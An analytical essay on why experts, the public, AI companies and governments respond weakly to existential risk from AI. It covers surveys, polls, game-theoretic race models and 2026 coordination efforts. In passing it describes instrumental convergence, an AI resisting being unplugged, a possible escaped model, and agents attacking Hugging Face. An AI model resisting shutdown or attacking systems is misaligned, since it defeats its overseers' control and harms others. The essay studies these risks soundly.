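*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small experiment on AI itself, in which 111 AI experts, mostly academics, each read one of four passages chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, another by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who describes a dramatic near future, and a third by Bill Joy, a computer scientist who warned in 2000 about several new technologies. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *Wired* article about blocking the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants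 rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading.

Readers were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic passage did no better than the *Wired* article. They found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four. With only 87 people left by that stage, about 22 per passage, Field could have detected only quite a large effect. The passages also differ in argument and tone, so isolating the effect of trust would require giving everyone the same text and changing only the author's name and employer at the top.

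Distrust of the industry is widespread. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 73% of the same sample were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. For those people, distrust is presumably part of the worry, since they can disbelieve a company's warnings and still think it might build something dangerous. Distrust better explains why sceptics remain sceptical, and it doesn't fit Coxon particularly well, since he gave up his job.

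### Do researchers act on their own estimates?

If ignorance or distance were the main obstacle to action, AI researchers should behave quite differently from the public, because they know the technology and many of them have given numerical estimates of the danger. Field's survey provides a modest test of this. Field asked experts how well they knew some basic ideas about AI safety, each of which takes an hour or so to learn, but did not measure in any detail what they did for a living.

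One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Russell uses it to argue that a superintelligent machine would prevent people from unplugging it. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Similarly, 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

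Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. Most of them therefore thought that people like themselves should be concerned about these risks, but hadn't looked into them. Part of the reason may be that they saw no hurry, since 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must have agreed both with that and with the need for concern about catastrophic risks. These views don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

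Experts who knew AI safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. This may be right, but the survey can't show it, because people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field invited replied. Ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field attended.

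Researchers seem to resemble the public more than one would expect. They agree with a general statement of concern and then return to work on something else. A person who specialises in recognising tumours on scans can reasonably reply that somebody needs to do that too. That defence is weaker for people who build the most advanced models, but even they can make opposite decisions based on the same estimate of the danger. Coxon thought the danger was a reason to leave Anthropic, while Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger, thought it was a reason to stay and work on alignment.

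### Concern, priority and willingness to pay

"Worry" covers several attitudes that are easy to confuse. Concern means thinking that something might go badly wrong. Priority means putting it ahead of other problems when one can't deal with them all. Willingness to sacrifice means accepting the loss of money or other benefits to reduce the danger.

Polls clearly show public concern about AI. Many respondents would also accept delay, though how many depends on the question. Axios' *Americans to business* (May 2025) reported that most people wanted companies to take their time with AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket* covers a Politico poll from September 2026.

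| Poll | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Suspending development, because AI is already good enough | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Building AI slowly and getting it right, even if breakthroughs have to wait | 77% |
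| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |

Support for a halt is more than twice as high in the third row as in the first, probably because the Quinnipiac respondents could also choose a slowdown, and 47% did. When a poll offers only a pause or no pause, people who want something milder have to pick one of them. The standards in the last row can be called popular with the most confidence, since only 9% of respondents opposed them.

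None of these questions involves a sacrifice by the respondent. The delay would mainly affect companies that most respondents distrust and breakthroughs that they don't yet have. Few people seem keen to give up the AI they already use. In the YouGov survey from October 2025, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about the technology, compared with 50% of all adults. A question that named a tax or a higher subscription price would better test willingness to pay. The amount could be very small, since CAISI's budget of about $15 million comes to some four cents per American, and the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs would come to less than 30 cents.

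So public unwillingness to pay is unlikely to explain why the government's testing centre is short of money. The public seems to support oversight of AI without making it a priority. The 8 in 10 who told the Associated Press that human control of AI was highly important did not have to rank it against other issues, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but politicians risk little by disappointing people who will vote on other issues, such as food prices.

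AI came up in the November midterm campaigns, mostly in arguments about data centres, which are large, local and easy to picture. A voter who cared more about superintelligence would have had trouble knowing how to vote, since few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

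## Why companies and governments wait for one another

Even leaders who expect superintelligence very soon may not prepare for it alone, because the value of each one's preparation depends on what the others do. A company that spends a year on safety instead of building a stronger model does the world little good if a rival builds the same model in that year.

### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race to build the next model or hold back for a year to work on safety. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

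| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both hold back. But a company that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so each must guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. So A's directors could sincerely want a slowdown, think B is 60% likely to join one, and still race.

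More rivals make this harder. If A had five rivals who decided independently, it would have to be about 92% sure of each to be two-thirds sure of them all.

An earlier forecast may raise the stakes, but it doesn't solve the problem, because doubling every number in the table leaves the two-thirds unchanged. A's directors can learn something about the technology from a survey of researchers, but nothing about B.

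Inspection would help more. If inspectors warned A early that B was racing, A might catch up and end with 1 instead of 0, and *q* would then need to be only one-half. A promise from B would help less than inspection because B would promise restraint whether or not it intended to race. Even if B intends to race, it gains from A's restraint (3 instead of 2). The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this kind in 1990.

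### When racing is itself a disaster

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer analyses a similar choice between two players who can each start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*. The table shows one player's payoffs for three values of *r*.

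| Damage *r* | Both start | You alone start | The other alone starts | Neither starts | What each player does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Starts, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Starts, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Does not start |

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r* whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts whenever *r* is below 1. The middle row, where *r* is between 1/2 and 1, is the prisoner's dilemma. With six players, this range widens to between 1/6 and 1, because each player who starts ignores the harm to five others.

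The dilemma disappears in the last row, because a player who believes that starting would do it more harm than good will hold back even without a treaty.

That result depends on the damages adding up. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which recursive self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, so two attempts are no more dangerous than one. With *r* at 3/2, it is then stable for neither player to start and also stable for both to start. He compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles, the other doesn't reduce the risk by going without them.

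In this version, a player should hold back if the chance that the other will also hold back is above 1/*r*. This threshold is again two-thirds when *r* is 3/2, but only a tenth when *r* is 10. Fear of disaster therefore reduces the trust that restraint requires, but it can't remove the need for trust altogether, because a player who is certain that the other will start has no reason to hold back.

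Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the dangerous equilibrium, and suggests that people drift into it. In his example, the tenants have always lit small candles, and one day the shop has only large ones. AI companies have similarly raced for years with models that could do much less harm.

The model leaves out a belief that matters a great deal inside the companies, that a careful leader can make its rivals safer. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that rivals copy responsible practices, and that this works best if the responsible company is ahead. If starting prevents more damage than it causes, a company could be right to start even when *r* is high, but every competitor can believe this about itself.

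### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described much the same predicament in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signers, while press reports at the time counted more than 1,200. Some of the signers help decide how fast their companies go, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

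They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate beyond anyone's power to understand or control them, so society might need "the option to buy time" to strengthen security and oversight. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

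The signers wrote that they don't slow down on their own because competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to. An engineer who worked at half speed would slow AI development even less than a company that did, since a colleague or an AI model would probably take over the work. Nolan's experts added that a company needs a neutral party to verify that its rivals have slowed too and to hold them all to the same rules.

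John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone holds an opinion and knows that the others hold it too. This should raise *q* only a little, because signers give up nothing by signing and the companies knew about the text in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

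Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved, which they could have done without falling behind a rival. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that one company can stop alone for a week or two, at least after a failure in its own systems, but no company has yet tried stopping alone for a year.

### Leaders who want a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

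In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI research has accelerated since the summer and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he expected progress to remain rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, because he thought that liability for any harm already gave each company the incentive to train its models safely. That is a reasonable argument about ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay for damage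 greater than its own value, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". This has some force against people who are building a technology they say they fear. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

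### Trump's objection about China

President Trump responded the day after Amodei's essay. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but also worried about losing the lead.

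The objection is strong against an American slowdown for which China offers nothing in return. A country with a six-month lead can slow down by only six months in total before its rival catches up, and Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two. Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

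The objection is much weaker against a slowdown that both countries could verify, and it hardly applies to the July statement, because developing verification tools slows nobody down. It also depends on the winner being able to control what it had built, since winning would bring no advantage without that control.

Amodei considers a Chinese lead a grave danger and wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions would let the United States slow down with less fear of being overtaken, but they also give Beijing a reason to see the whole plan as a way to hold China back. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

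Yet later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The channel may stop one side from mistaking an escaped model for an attack, but it can't be used to verify a slowdown. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. One likely reason is that satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same whatever it is computing.

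### Why institutions hold back

Governments also neglect preparations that would give no rival an advantage, so rivalry is only part of the explanation. Political scientists and economists have several explanations for this neglect.

#### Everyone benefits but one side pays

If one country makes superintelligence safer, people everywhere benefit, but its own taxpayers pay for it. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so a US government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the lives it might save.

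Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this kind of problem in the laboratory in 2000. Participants in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a fund that benefited the whole group. Contributions shrank over ten rounds, but rose when participants could pay to punish those who gave little. This supports an objection to Amodei's plan that David Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, makes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf argues that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators are effective only because the state can impose serious penalties.

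Countries overcame the obstacle in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses an official American estimate that the benefits to the country would be about 65 times the cost even if no other country took part, which puts Conitzer's *r* well above 1.

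#### Elections come sooner than disasters

A politician who prepares for a distant disaster spends money now, and a successor may get the credit. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with votes in American counties. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

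The evidence on AI is thinner. In September, shortly before the midterm elections, the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries criticised Republican leaders for letting House members go home for the rest of the month. His criticism shows impatience with Congress more than the effect of elections. Institutions can also be slow for other reasons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

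The Netherlands plans and funds flood protection largely independently of elections. Since 2012, a law has provided a dedicated fund, worth more than a billion euros a year on average, and a commissioner who proposes a programme every year. But the Dutch began building their large flood barriers only after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953.

#### Nobody owns the problem

When several offices share responsibility, each can assume that another is dealing with the danger. In the United States, the National Security Agency, CAISI, the Commerce Department and the Super Intelligence Force share oversight of advanced models. After Amodei's essay, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett expected officials from several fields to meet about the next steps, and Johnson wanted "one big meeting" with the industry, but neither named anyone who was already responsible.

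Secrecy makes it even harder to tell who is responsible. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the government's rules for reviewing advanced models.

NASA had a similar problem with asteroids. In 2014 its inspector general found that one official was managing a loose collection of projects for finding dangerous ones. In 2016 the agency created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which later oversaw its deflection test. An office for superintelligence would have a harder job, because AI companies lobby governments and their systems improve every year.

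#### Officials can choose their expert

Officials who prefer not to act can nearly always find a prominent person who agrees with them. In September, Amodei and Hassabis wanted a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "we don't need any new laws". Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen".

Experts who share the worry don't always agree either. In October Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the participants were picturing completely different outcomes.

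To resolve a dispute about smoking in 1962, US Surgeon General Luther Terry let the tobacco industry and health organisations strike any name from a list of about 150 candidates for a review panel. He also excluded anyone who had taken a public position. The ten people he appointed concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A panel on superintelligence could be chosen the same way, but it would not have decades of death records to examine, as the smoking panel did.

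#### Money and lobbying

About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown could hurt millions of people with pensions as well as AI companies. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei called for restraint when his own company was winning. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November, whereas Altman had said OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions".

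Industry money also goes directly into politics. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Lobbying can delay a law without defeating it, as happened in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Anthropic supported and that left out the first bill's broad liability for catastrophic harm.

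### The case for holding back

Officials may also have good reasons to wait. Forecasts of human-level AI have been wrong by decades, and a minister who acted on every alarming prediction would waste a lot of money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the removal of "onerous regulations" as necessary for American leadership. Delaying AI would also harm people. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

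Early rules can also protect leading companies, because large firms can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found evidence of this after the European Union began to enforce its data protection law in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week, but they tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, although it persisted among advertising suppliers.

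Rules that apply only to the largest developers, as SB 53's main duties do, are less likely to entrench those companies than a speed limit, which could freeze the present ranking. Amodei even says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". Satya Nadella of Microsoft supports deliberate pacing but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control it.

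These are good reasons to be wary of a speed limit now. They are weak objections to the July request, because a government that distrusts the forecasts can still pay for tools it may never need.

### What should happen if forecasts shorten further

Each explanation implies a different reaction from companies and governments if the expected date moves closer. Many forecasts shortened sharply during 2026, which makes that year a first test of the explanations.

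| Explanation | What it predicts as forecasts shorten | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual doubt | Leaders call for joint restraint but keep racing until they can check on one another | Largely this, apart from OpenAI's short pauses |
| Everyone benefits but one side pays | Countries still do too little, unless one expects to gain from acting alone | The US blocked some models alone but refused to slow down |
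| Short electoral terms | Politicians act once the expected date falls within their term | Trump rejected a slowdown despite forecasts for 2027 |
| No responsible agency | Little changes until someone has a clear duty to act | New bodies and duties appeared, but responsibility remained divided |
| Choice of experts | Inaction continues while any prominent expert is calm | Trump dismissed the warnings, and Huang and Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown |
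| Commercial interest | Resistance grows with the money at stake | Mixed: Meta and Nvidia resisted, while Anthropic and OpenAI asked for rules |

Short electoral terms are the weakest of these explanations. Trump's term runs until January 2029, well past the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. If the main obstacle were that the date fell too far in the future, he should now be hurrying to prepare. He evidently doesn't believe the forecast, which is better explained by leaders' choice of which experts to listen to.

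Commercial interest can give leading AI companies reasons to support a slowdown as well as to oppose one. A slowdown imposed on everyone would hurt them less than one they adopted alone, and might even protect their lead. Their support for common rules is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they are willing to make sacrifices.

Incidents seem to have influenced governments and companies more than forecasts have. OpenAI's pauses and the White House's reporting rule each followed an incident. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) likewise considers major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

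Mutual doubt about whether rivals would slow down fits the companies' behaviour best so far, but it is also the explanation that makes them look best, since it lets each one blame the others. Reliable verification would test it, because a company that kept racing after seeing that its rivals had slowed down would have had some other reason all along.
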